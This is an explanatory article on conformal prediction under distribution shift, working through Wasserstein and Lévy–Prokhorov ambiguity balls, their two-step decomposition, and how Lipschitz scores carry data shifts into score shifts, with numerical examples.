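# Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods for conformal prediction under distribution shift

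## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and how does a shift break it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, a model that estimates a parcel's weight from a photograph would return a range of weights instead of one number, and an image classifier would return a short list of labels. The method works with any model, however accurate, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It does assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used for calibration. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, the set may contain the true answer less often than promised. Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods are two ways to specify in advance how much shift a prediction set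 must allow for.

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the earliest form of conformal prediction in 1998, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Split conformal prediction, the version in common use, dates from 2002. It needs little compute because it fits the model only once.

### The procedure

Each input x has a label y, which may be a number or a class. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The user chooses a tolerated miss rate α, so the target coverage is 1 − α.

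1. Fit a model on one part of the data and build from it a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits input x. Larger is worse.
2. Take n further labelled examples that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration data. Compute their scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
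4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below q̂.

In regression, a common score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The prediction set is then the interval f(x) ± q̂. In classification, the score can be the negative of the probability that the model gives to the label, so the set contains every label whose probability is high enough. Coverage holds for any score, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor score makes the sets too large to be useful.

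Suppose the parcel model's errors on nine calibration parcels, in kilograms, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.6. With α = 0.20, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 1.4, and a parcel with a predicted weight of 5 kg gets the interval from 3.6 to 6.4. With α = 0.10, the threshold is the ninth score, 2.6. With α = 0.05, k = 10, but there are only nine scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set contains every weight, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but gives no information about the parcel's weight.

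### Why coverage holds

The proof relies on exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, so that, given the values without their order, every order is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, although these depend on one another. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives a stationary time series with dependence as an example that is not exchangeable. Each observation has the same distribution, but neighbors in time resemble each other, so some orders are more likely than others.

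Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new input's true label. We don't observe this score, but the prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. Assume for now that k ≤ n and that no two scores tie.

If Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank among all n + 1 scores is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ > q̂, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k + 1. Coverage therefore occurs exactly when the test score has rank k or lower. So far the argument uses only counting, so it holds for any list of numbers.

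Exchangeability comes in at the next step and nowhere else. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the test score is equally likely to hold each of the n + 1 ranks, and so

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up raises coverage above the target by less than 1/(n+1), and ties can only raise it further. The formula uses n + 1 because the test score counts as one of the ranked items. With n = 100 and α = 0.10, the correct choice is the 91st smallest score, which gives coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th would give 90/101, or 89.1%, which is below the 90% target.

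"Equally likely" depends on two requirements. First, the score function must treat all n + 1 points alike. It does, because the user built it from other data and applies the same function to every point. If the user had also fitted the model to the calibration examples, overfitting would give them misleadingly low scores, and the test score would tend to rank near the top. Second, the test point must have "no special status" among the calibration data, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it. Exchangeable variables all share one distribution, so a test point from any other distribution breaks exchangeability.

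Even without a shift, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over draws of the calibration data and the test point. Coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties and when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the coverage obtained from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). At α = 0.10, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for n = 99 and 0.3 points for n = 9,999. The guarantee also does not hold for each input separately. The prediction sets may cover too seldom for heavy parcels and too often for light ones, and still have 90% coverage overall.

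### The exponential example: every score rises by 0.2

Two standard functions quantify the loss from a shift. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, of a score S is F(t) = P(S ≤ t). The β-quantile is the smallest t with F(t) ≥ β. For a score that equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, the CDF is 0 below 1, 0.8 from 1 up to 3, and 1 at 3 and above. Its 0.8-quantile is 1 and its 0.9-quantile is 3.

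The coverage of a fixed threshold q is F(q), where F is the CDF of the test scores. As the calibration data grow, q̂ converges (for well-behaved score distributions) to the (1−α)-quantile of the distribution of calibration scores.

If the scores follow the standard exponential distribution, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t) for t ≥ 0, and α = 0.10, the ordinary threshold q satisfies 1 − e^(−q) = 0.90. This gives q = ln 10 ≈ 2.303.

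Now let every test score rise by 0.2, as would happen if the model's absolute errors all grew by that amount. A shifted score S + 0.2 is at or below 2.303 only if S is at or below 2.103, so coverage becomes

F(2.103) = 1 − 0.1 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.878.

If every score rises by 0.2, coverage falls from 90% to about 87.8%. The coverage gap, which is the promised coverage minus the coverage obtained, is then about 2.2 percentage points. Misses increase by about 22%, from 10% to 12.2% of cases. A rise of 1 would reduce coverage to 72.8%, and a rise of 2.303 would reduce it to zero. If every score fell by 0.2 instead, coverage would increase to 91.8%.

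More calibration data do not restore the coverage lost to the shift, because they only make the estimated quantile of the pre-shift score distribution more precise. Average coverage after the shift is 87.8% with either 99 or a million calibration scores.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tests how shifts affect coverage on nine public regression datasets. The experiment split each dataset at random into thirds for training, calibration and testing, fitted a random forest, and set the threshold for 95% coverage. It then reweighted the test third so that inputs further along the direction in which the inputs vary most counted for more, or for less. Over 50 random splits, even small reweightings frequently took coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. The shift was artificial, and the paper calls the experiment "essentially" a simulation, but it also cites a natural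 case. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes, the accuracy of published models dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

The usual way to validate a model is to split one dataset at random, which makes the calibration and test portions exchangeable. Coverage of 90% on such a split is therefore close to a mathematical certainty, and it is almost no evidence of how well the method will cover next year's data.

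### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Protection against shifts "up to a certain size" requires a way to measure the shift from the calibration distribution P to the test distribution Q. Optimal transport treats P as a heap of sand with total mass 1 and measures what it takes to reshape the heap into Q. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution whose marginals are P and Q. It can be read as a plan that specifies how much mass goes from each place to each other place.

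Let P be the two-point score distribution from above, with mass 0.8 at 1 and 0.2 at 3, and let Q put mass 0.5 on each point. One coupling of P and Q moves 0.3 of the mass from 1 to 3 and leaves the rest in place. The independent coupling moves 0.4 from 1 to 3 and 0.1 from 3 to 1, for a total of 0.5, although moving 0.3 is enough to turn P into Q.

The total variation distance, TV, is the smallest fraction of mass that any coupling has to move, no matter how far. Here it is 0.3. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prefer this form because it makes TV a transport problem like the others. It agrees with the textbook definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. (The event "the score is 3" has probability 0.2 under P and 0.5 under Q.)

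The Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1 takes account of how far the mass travels:

W_p(P, Q) = (the least average of distanceᵖ over all couplings)^(1/p).

In the example, W₁ = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and W₂ = √(0.3 × 2²) ≈ 1.10. Higher orders give more weight to mass that moves far. As the order goes to infinity, the limit W_∞ is the smallest distance r for which some coupling moves all the mass by no more than r. Here W_∞ = 2, and it would still be 2 if only a thousandth of the mass had to move that far.

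Because scores are single numbers, these distances have simpler formulas, which Correia and Louizos (2025) give in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. W_p depends only on the differences between the two quantile functions, and W₁ is the area between the two CDFs. In the example, the CDFs differ by 0.3 over a stretch of length 2, so W₁ is again 0.6.

If both points of P instead move up by 0.2, the mass sits at 1.2 and 3.2.

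| Change to P | TV | W₁ | W₂ | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 of the mass goes from 1 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 2 |
| All of the mass goes up by 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second change is the largest possible in TV distance, because the old and new distributions have no points in common, but it is the smaller of the two changes in every Wasserstein distance.

In the exponential example, the rise of 0.2 also has W_p = 0.2 for every p, while its TV is 1 − e^−0.2 ≈ 0.181. Correia and Louizos show that the coverage gap cannot exceed the TV between the two distributions. The bound holds here but is loose, allowing a loss of 18 percentage points when the actual loss is 2.2.

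The other family of measures, the f-divergences, compares densities and ignores distance. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(dQ/dP), where dQ/dP is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t−1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Both are infinite whenever Q puts mass where P has none.

### Two questions for any set of shifts

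A user who knows the density ratio dQ/dP can correct for the shift by weighting each calibration score by the ratio at its data point, weighting the candidate test point the same way, and taking the quantile of the weighted scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores coverage of 1 − α. They also note that the ratio has to be known or estimated, which is feasible mainly when only the inputs or only the label frequencies have changed.

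Without that knowledge, one can specify a set of test distributions, called an ambiguity set, and require coverage for every distribution in it. The set is usually a ball around P, which contains all distributions within a given distance of P. *When Environments Shift* (2026) names two main kinds in robust conformal prediction, f-divergence balls and Lévy–Prokhorov balls. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball allows every point to move a little and a small fraction of points to move anywhere.

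The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, where the ball often serves another purpose. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) puts a W_∞ ball around the observed sample, large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. This protects against having too little data when there is no shift. Ordinary conformal prediction handles the same problem by moving to a slightly higher rank in the sorted list of scores, whereas the ball adds a fixed amount to a score from that list. A ball that protects against distribution shift has to cover a real difference between P and Q, which remains however large the sample gets.

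For any ambiguity set of score distributions there are two quantities to work out, which Aolaritei and colleagues define as follows.

- The **worst-case quantile** at level β is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) that the β-quantile takes over the set. With β = 1 − α it answers the question of how high the threshold must be.
- The **worst-case coverage** at a threshold q is the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) that F(q) takes over the set. It answers the question of how low coverage can go if the threshold stays put.

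These give the same information. A threshold q gives coverage of at least β under a distribution exactly when q is at or above that distribution's β-quantile. So q gives this coverage under every distribution in the set exactly when it is at or above the largest of their β-quantiles. As Cauchois and colleagues point out, this worst-case quantile is the smallest threshold that works. A higher threshold makes the prediction sets larger than they need to be.

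A simple ambiguity set contains only the standard exponential distribution and the same distribution shifted up by 0.2. Their 0.9-quantiles are 2.303 and 2.503, so the worst-case quantile is 2.503. At the ordinary threshold of 2.303, their coverages are 90% and 87.8%, so the worst-case coverage is 87.8%. Here we can check both distributions, but a ball contains infinitely many, so finding its worst member requires an argument about what the ball contains.

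## What shifts do Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov balls contain?

The radius r of a Wasserstein ball around the calibration distribution P limits an average of the distances that mass travels if the order p is finite, and the longest of those distances if p = ∞.

### Limiting the average movement or the largest

Let P put all its mass at one point, and move a fraction m of that mass a distance d. Then W_p = m^(1/p) × d, so the new distribution stays in the ball as long as d ≤ r/m^(1/p). With r = 0.2, the mass can travel at most this far:

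| Fraction of mass moved | W₁ | W₂ | W₄ | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

A Wasserstein ball of any finite order allows a small enough fraction of the mass to move arbitrarily far. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an example from Dudley on the real line, in which a distribution has mass 1 − 1/n at 0 and mass 1/n at n. As n grows, the mass at n shrinks and moves farther from 0, but the W₁ distance between this distribution and a point mass at 0 is always 1.

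With a finite sample, the radius acts as a limit on the total distance the data points can move. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) uses a known result about minimizing the worst-case average loss over a W₁ ball of radius r. When the data space is convex and the loss is concave in the data, the worst case is the same as if each data point could move separately, with an average distance of at most r. For 100 points and r = 0.2, the total distance is at most 20, so every point could move by 0.2, or one point could move by 20 while the others stay put.

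*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that W_∞ depends only on the largest transport distance. A W_∞ ball therefore suits a sensor with a known maximum error. It is a poor model of data with occasional gross mistakes, because a mistake in one case in a million requires the same radius as a mistake in every case.

In many real shifts, every measurement is slightly off and a few are completely wrong. A W₁ ball can include such a shift, but the radius it needs depends on how far off those few are, which the user rarely knows.

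### The Lévy–Prokhorov ball

The Lévy–Prokhorov (LP) ball has a separate parameter for each part of the shift. Fix a distance ε ≥ 0 and define

LP_ε(P, Q) = the least mass, over all couplings of P and Q, that travels farther than ε.

The LP ball with local radius ε and global radius ρ contains all distributions Q with LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ. The local radius has the units of the data, and the global radius is a fraction of the probability mass. LP_ε(P, Q) is the optimal transport cost between P and Q when moving mass a distance of at most ε has cost 0 and moving it any farther has cost 1.

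The earlier score distribution P has mass 0.8 at 1 and 0.2 at 3. Suppose Q has mass 0.75 at 1.2, 0.20 at 3.2 and 0.05 at 50. One coupling raises 0.95 of the mass by 0.2 and moves the other 0.05 from 1 to 50. Every coupling must move at least 0.05 of the mass by more than 0.2, because P has no mass near 50. So LP_0.2(P, Q) = 0.05, and Q lies in the ball with ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05.

Balls with other pairs of radii contain this Q too. If ε is below 0.2, all the mass moves farther than ε, so ρ has to be 1. If ε is 47 or more, ρ can be 0, because a coupling can supply all the mass at 50 from the mass at 3, a distance of 47. A single shift thus has a curve of valid radii, and a larger ε never requires a larger ρ.

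Two familiar balls are special cases:

- With ε = 0, any movement at all counts toward ρ, so LP₀ is the TV distance and the ball is a TV ball of radius ρ.
- With ρ = 0, no mass may travel farther than ε, so the ball is a W_∞ ball of radius ε.

If ρ > 0 and the data can take arbitrarily large values, no Wasserstein ball contains the LP ball, because a fraction ρ of the mass may travel any distance. Every Wasserstein ball of finite order, however, fits inside some LP ball. If no two points are more than D apart, with D ≥ ε, then W₁ ≤ ε + (D − ε)ρ by an argument that Gibbs and Su use: at most a fraction ρ of the mass travels farther than ε, and none travels farther than D. For scores between 0 and 50, with ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05, this bound is 2.69. The Q above nearly reaches it, with W₁ = 2.64.

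### A small move for everything, then a large move for a few

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that one can reach every distribution in the LP ball in two steps. The first step changes P into an intermediate distribution P̃ by moving every point at most ε. The second step takes at most a fraction ρ of the mass of P̃ and puts it anywhere. In symbols, the LP ball is the union of the TV balls

{Q : TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ} over all P̃ with W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε.

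The proof must show that the two steps always produce a distribution in the ball and that they can produce every distribution in it. Let Z₁, Z̃ and Z₂ be random points with distributions P, P̃ and Q. For 0-or-1 costs like these, some coupling attains the minimum, so we can work with it directly.

**The two steps stay in the ball.** Suppose W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε and TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ. Then there is a coupling of Z₁ ~ P and Z̃ ~ P̃ that keeps them within ε of each other, and a coupling of Z̃ and Z₂ ~ Q in which they differ with probability at most ρ. The gluing lemma joins these into one joint distribution of all three points. Under this distribution, Z₂ is within ε of Z₁ whenever Z₂ = Z̃, so Z₁ and Z₂ are more than ε apart with probability at most ρ. Hence LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

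**The two steps reach the whole ball.** Suppose LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ, and take the best coupling of Z₁ and Z₂. Define the intermediate point by

Z̃ = Z₂ if Z₂ is within ε of Z₁, and Z̃ = Z₁ otherwise.

Then Z̃ is always within ε of Z₁, so W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε. Z̃ differs from Z₂ only when Z₂ is farther than ε from Z₁, which has probability at most ρ, so TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ.

In the numerical example, this construction first leaves 0.05 of the mass at 1 and raises everything else by 0.2, then moves the 0.05 from 1 to 50. Raising everything by 0.2 first and then moving 0.05 from 1.2 to 50 would work equally well. We can also reverse the order of the steps, replacing the few points first and then moving everything slightly, because LP_ε is symmetric (we can read any coupling backwards).

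### Noise, outliers and what they may depend on

The same result has a form that is closer to how data go wrong. Let Z have the calibration distribution P. A distribution Q is in the LP ball exactly when it is the distribution of a point Z′ such that

Z′ = Z + N if B = 0, and Z′ = C if B = 1.

Here N is noise of length at most ε, B equals 1 for outliers, which occur with probability at most ρ, and C is the outlier's value, which can have any distribution. For a given Q, the best coupling of Z₁ and Z₂ gives these variables. If Z₂ is farther than ε from Z₁, then B = 1 and C = Z₂. Otherwise, B = 0 and N = Z₂ − Z₁.

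The noise, the flag and the outlier's value may all depend on Z and on each other, so the ball is much larger than a model with random noise and random errors. Suppose a threshold covers 90% of cases, and 5% of all cases turn into outliers that it always misses. If the outliers occur at random, nine-tenths of them replace cases that the threshold would have covered, and coverage falls by 4.5 percentage points. If they replace only covered cases, coverage falls by 5 points. Bennouna and Van Parys find the same pattern for average losses. In their worst case, the outliers replace the data points with the smallest losses, after allowing for noise, and each outlier has the largest possible loss.

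Dependence matters even more for the noise. In the exponential example, raising every score by 0.2 reduced coverage from 90% to 87.8%. If a coin toss decided whether each score rose or fell by 0.2, coverage would be 89.8%. Ordinary sensor noise in an image is closer to the coin toss, because it raises some scores and lowers others. The pixel changes that raise the score differ from one image to the next, so noise that raises every score has to depend on the image. An LP ball includes such adversarial noise, so a user whose noise is random gets larger prediction sets than they need.

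### Noisy cameras and mislabelled images

Aolaritei and colleagues simulate a shift of this type on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs). They scale the images by their mean and standard deviation and add independent noise, drawn uniformly between −u and u, to every pixel value of the test images. They also replace a random fraction p of the test labels with a neighboring label. The mildest setting has u = 0.25 and p = 0.01.

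A data point Z is an image with its label. The noise N changes each pixel by at most 0.25 and does not change the label. The flag B is 1 for the 1% of images that get a wrong label. For these images, C is the noisy image with its wrong label. C depends heavily on Z because it shows the same digit.

The global radius is ρ = 0.01. The local radius depends on the distance used between images. If the distance is the largest change in any pixel, ε = 0.25. With the Euclidean distance, the length of the noise in an MNIST image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels can be up to 0.25 × √784 = 7 and is typically about 4.

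The distance also has to cover labels. If digits are treated as ordinary numbers, changing a 3 into a 4 is a move of length 1. In the experiment's harshest setting, with u = 1, a ball with ε = 1 in the largest-change distance would then allow a wrong label on every image. For label errors to count only toward ρ, different labels must be defined as more than ε apart.

Neither a TV ball nor a W_∞ ball describes this shift well. The clean images have pixel values on a finite grid, while the noise is continuous, so P could have produced practically none of the noisy images, and the TV distance is 1. The W_∞ distance is large because 1% of the labels are wrong.

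With labels kept apart in this way, the ball with ε = 0.25 and ρ = 0.01 also contains many shifts that nobody simulated. All images may become darker by up to 0.25 per pixel, an attacker may choose the changes for each image separately, or a faulty camera may return a black frame in 1% of cases. The ball does not contain a shift in which the share of sevens rises from 10% to 15%, because this moves 5% of the mass from other labels to seven and ρ allows only 1%. Aolaritei and colleagues mention changes in population demographics as an example of a global shift. An LP ball can include such changes, but each percentage point of the population that changes group uses up 0.01 of ρ.

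### From Prokhorov's metric to two separate radii

The idea of comparing distributions in this way is much older than conformal prediction. As Gibbs and Su recount, Paul Lévy introduced a distance between CDFs on the real line in 1925, and Yuri Prokhorov extended it to general spaces in 1956. Prokhorov's metric is the smallest r for which

Q(A) ≤ P(A^r) + r for every set A,

where A^r contains all points within distance r of A. Probabilists value it mainly because convergence in this metric is the same as weak convergence, the standard sense in which a sequence of distributions approaches a limit.

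The definition uses r as both a distance and a probability, so the Prokhorov distance depends on the units of the scores. Suppose the scores in the numerical example are in kilograms. All but 5% of the probability mass moves by 0.2, and the Prokhorov distance is 0.2. A ball of that radius would allow 20% outliers, although only 5% occur. In grams, the small moves have length 200 and the Prokhorov distance becomes 1, its maximum, so a ball of that radius contains every distribution.

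Volker Strassen's theorem of 1965 links Prokhorov's condition on sets to couplings. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* states it with two separate radii, and this 2014 paper uses it to prove results about the stability of estimators. In the notation used here, the condition

Q(A) ≤ P(A^ε) + ρ for every set A

holds exactly when some coupling of P and Q moves at most a fraction ρ of the mass farther than ε.

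One direction is easy. If such a coupling exists and Z₂ falls in A, then Z₁ is within ε of A unless the pair is one of the few that are far apart. This gives the inequality. For the other direction, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses the duality of optimal transport, which has an economic reading. Imagine a company that buys sand where P has it and sells it where Q needs it, and whose markup between any two places never exceeds the transport cost. Duality means that the company's largest possible profit equals the least transport cost. Since the cost is always 0 or 1, it is enough to consider prices that are also 0 or 1. The company then sells at price 1 inside some set A. It must pay 1 everywhere within ε of A, because transport over such distances is free. Its profit is Q(A) − P(A^ε), and therefore

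LP_ε(P, Q) = the largest value of Q(A) − P(A^ε) over all sets A (strictly, the supremum).

With this formula, a single set can show that Q lies outside a ball. In the sevens example, let A be the set of all images labeled seven. Then Q(A) = 0.15, and P(A^ε) = 0.10 if images with different labels are more than ε apart, so LP_ε is at least 0.05.

Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate small departures from their assumptions, adopted these neighborhoods early, and Peter Huber's 1981 book *Robust Statistics* treats them at length. They allow small errors in all observations and gross errors in a few, which are the departures that robust methods are meant to tolerate. *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) studies how to test which of two distributions produced the data when each is known only approximately. For neighborhoods with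 a certain mathematical structure, the best worst-case test is an ordinary test between one fixed pair of distributions, so a problem about infinitely many distributions reduces to a problem about two.

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Erdoğan and Iyengar were the first to use LP balls as ambiguity sets, in 2006. They worked on decisions that must satisfy a constraint with a given probability, and they used Prokhorov's single radius. Bennouna and Van Parys replaced that radius with a set of possible noise values, which need not be a ball, and a separate maximum fraction of corrupted data. They also derived an exact formula for the worst-case average loss, where Erdoğan and Iyengar had an approximation.

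Starting from corrupted data, Bennouna and Van Parys show that the clean distributions that could have produced them form exactly an LP ball around the corrupted distribution. Conformal prediction starts from the calibration data instead, and the test data are the corrupted ones, but the mathematics is the same because LP_ε is symmetric. Aolaritei and colleagues prove the random-variable form differently.

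Bennouna and Van Parys give large losses more weight, whereas much of robust statistics tries to identify outliers and reduce their influence. They argue that recognizing outliers requires assumptions about the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance, and they make no such assumptions.

### Why LP_ε is not a metric

Prokhorov's distance is a metric, but LP_ε with a fixed ε > 0 is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three distributions put all their mass at 0, ε and 2ε, respectively. LP_ε is 0 between the first and second, and between the second and third, because the mass has to travel only ε. Between the first and third it has to travel 2ε, so LP_ε is 1, but the triangle inequality would require it to be at most 0.

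Aolaritei and colleagues call LP_ε a "pseudo-metric", which usually means a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but can be zero between different objects. Wang, a coauthor, uses "pseudo-divergence" in a May 2025 MIT thesis, *Robust Inference via Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*. That term fits better because divergences need not satisfy the triangle inequality. The choice of term does not affect the decomposition, because its proof does not use a triangle inequality for LP_ε.

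A weaker rule does hold, in which the local radii add up as well:

LP_(ε+δ)(P, R) ≤ LP_ε(P, Q) + LP_δ(Q, R).

This follows from gluing the two couplings together. If a point travels farther than ε + δ in total, it must travel farther than ε on the way to Q or farther than δ on the way to R. The bounds on successive shifts therefore add. For example, if at most 1% of a camera's images change by more than ε = 0.1 each year, then the shift after three years lies within a ball with ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.03.

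## How does a shift in the data become a shift in the scores?

Users usually know about a shift in the data, such as how much noise a camera adds or what share of the labels is wrong. But to set the threshold, we need to know which score distributions a ball of data distributions can produce.

That depends on how steep the score function is. A score s is k-Lipschitz if

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ k × distance(z, z′) for all data points z and z′,

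where a data point is an input together with its label. The constant k limits how fast the score can change as a data point moves.

### From radii (ε, ρ) to radii (kε, ρ)

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if the score is k-Lipschitz and Q is in the LP ball with radii ε and ρ around P, then the score distribution under Q is in the LP ball with radii kε and ρ around the score distribution under P.

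The proof starts with a coupling of Z₁ ~ P and Z₂ ~ Q in which the two points are more than ε apart with probability at most ρ. The scores s(Z₁) and s(Z₂) then form a coupling of the two score distributions. By the Lipschitz condition, the scores can differ by more than kε only if the points are more than ε apart, so this happens with probability at most ρ.

With k = 4 and ε = 0.05, every score may rise by 0.2. In the exponential example, that rise reduced coverage from 90% to 87.8%. The global radius stays the same, because if 1% of the data points are outliers, at most 1% of the scores are outliers.

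The same coupling shows that the W_p distance between the score distributions is at most k × W_p(P, Q), for every order p. The TV distance needs no Lipschitz condition at all. Identical points have identical scores, so computing scores can never increase the fraction of mass that has to move. (f-divergences have the same property.)

### The score ball is larger than necessary

The result goes in one direction only. The score ball also contains distributions that no shift in the data ball can produce.

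Suppose the score is one minus the probability that a classifier gives to the label, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.05, the score ball still contains a distribution with 5% of its mass at 50. This does no harm, because scores of 1 and 50 both exceed any threshold below 1.

The score ball's local radius, kε, can be larger than necessary because k is the score's steepest slope anywhere, and the data may lie where the score is flat. Suppose the score is s(x) = max(0, 10(x − 1)), the calibration inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and ε = 0.2. No input can move past 0.7, so every score remains 0. But k = 10, so the score ball allows every score to rise by 2.

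Coverage still holds in such cases, but the prediction sets are larger than they need to be. The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for pairs of points at most ε apart, one of which comes from P, so a constant that holds near the data would be enough. For a neural network, that constant is hard to compute.

### The constant for absolute-error regression

For the score |y − f(x)|, the triangle inequality gives

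|s(x, y) − s(x′, y′)| ≤ |y − y′| + |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |y − y′| + L‖x − x′‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the model f. The constant k then depends on how the user combines the movement of the input and the movement of the label into one distance:

| Distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′) | k |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two movements | the larger of 1 and L |
| Euclidean, √(‖x − x′‖² + (y − y′)²) | √(1 + L²) |
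| The larger of the two movements | 1 + L |
| Only inputs can move | L |

In the parcel example, the label is in kilograms and the input is a photograph, so measuring both with a single distance requires an arbitrary conversion rate. Bounding the two changes separately is simpler. If L = 0.5 kg per unit of image distance, photographs change by at most 0.2 units, and the scales are off by at most 0.05 kg, then no score changes by more than 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 kg. This bound can replace kε.

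For a linear model, the bound is tight in the upward direction. An adversary can move every point so that its error, and therefore its score, grows by the full kε.

### Continuity is not enough

In the first version of their paper, Aolaritei and colleagues write that the Lipschitz condition holds trivially if the score is continuous and the data space is compact, which for numerical data means closed and bounded. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. It is continuous, but moving from 0 to t changes it by √t, which is 1/√t times the distance moved. When t is 0.0001, the change is 0.01, a hundred times the distance. The ratio grows without limit as t shrinks, so no k is large enough to satisfy the condition.

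A continuous score on a compact space satisfies a condition weaker than Lipschitz continuity that is often sufficient. Let ω(ε) be the largest difference in score between two points at most ε apart. Then ω(ε) goes to 0 as ε does, and the coupling proof works with ω(ε) in place of kε. For the square root, ω(ε) = √ε, so a local radius of 0.01 on the data becomes 0.1 on the scores.

The same problem can arise with a common classification score, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the label. The size of its slope with respect to p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. But its slope with respect to the logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities, is at most √2 in Euclidean distance, so the score is Lipschitz whenever the logits are. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via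 Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that most deep networks are Lipschitz, but that attention-based ones, such as transformers, are an exception.

### Which norm for images?

In the MNIST example, noise of up to 0.25 per pixel had size 0.25 in the maximum norm and up to 7 in the Euclidean norm. The same noise level on a 224 × 224 color image, which has 150,528 values, can reach a Euclidean size of 97.

The smaller radius is no gain in itself, because k also depends on the norm. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In the maximum norm, k is the sum of the absolute weights. In the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, two extreme cases look like this:

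| The score is | k, maximum norm | kε | k, Euclidean norm | kε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average of all pixels | 1 | 0.25 | 1/28 | 0.25 |
| the value of one pixel | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 |

The noise can change either score by at most 0.25. Both norms give this bound for the average, but for the single pixel the Euclidean bound is 28 times too large, because a Euclidean ball of radius 7 includes images in which one pixel changes by 7 and the others stay the same. The maximum norm is therefore the right one for noise that is limited per pixel.

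Many of the available guarantees, however, are for the Euclidean norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that if we know only the classifier's outputs on noisy inputs, Gaussian noise, the usual tool, protects against exactly the perturbations in a Euclidean ball. A Euclidean radius of 0.25 is far smaller than the per-pixel noise above, despite the similar number. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by 0.0045, or about one of the 256 brightness levels if the values run from 0 to 1.

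### Distances between class labels

A classification score can jump when the label changes and the input does not. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 and "dog" 0.01, relabeling the image from cat to dog raises the score from 0.03 to 0.99. If the classes are numbered so that the distance between cat and dog is 1, the Lipschitz constant k must be at least 0.96. A local radius ε that permits this relabeling must be at least 1, so kε is at least 0.96, and the score ball allows nearly every score to rise to the top of the range. The resulting threshold would admit almost every label for every image.

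As in the MNIST example, the remedy is to put different labels more than ε apart, so that wrong labels count only toward ρ. The simplest such distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′) is ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and infinity otherwise. The constant k then only has to limit how the score changes with the input while the label stays fixed.

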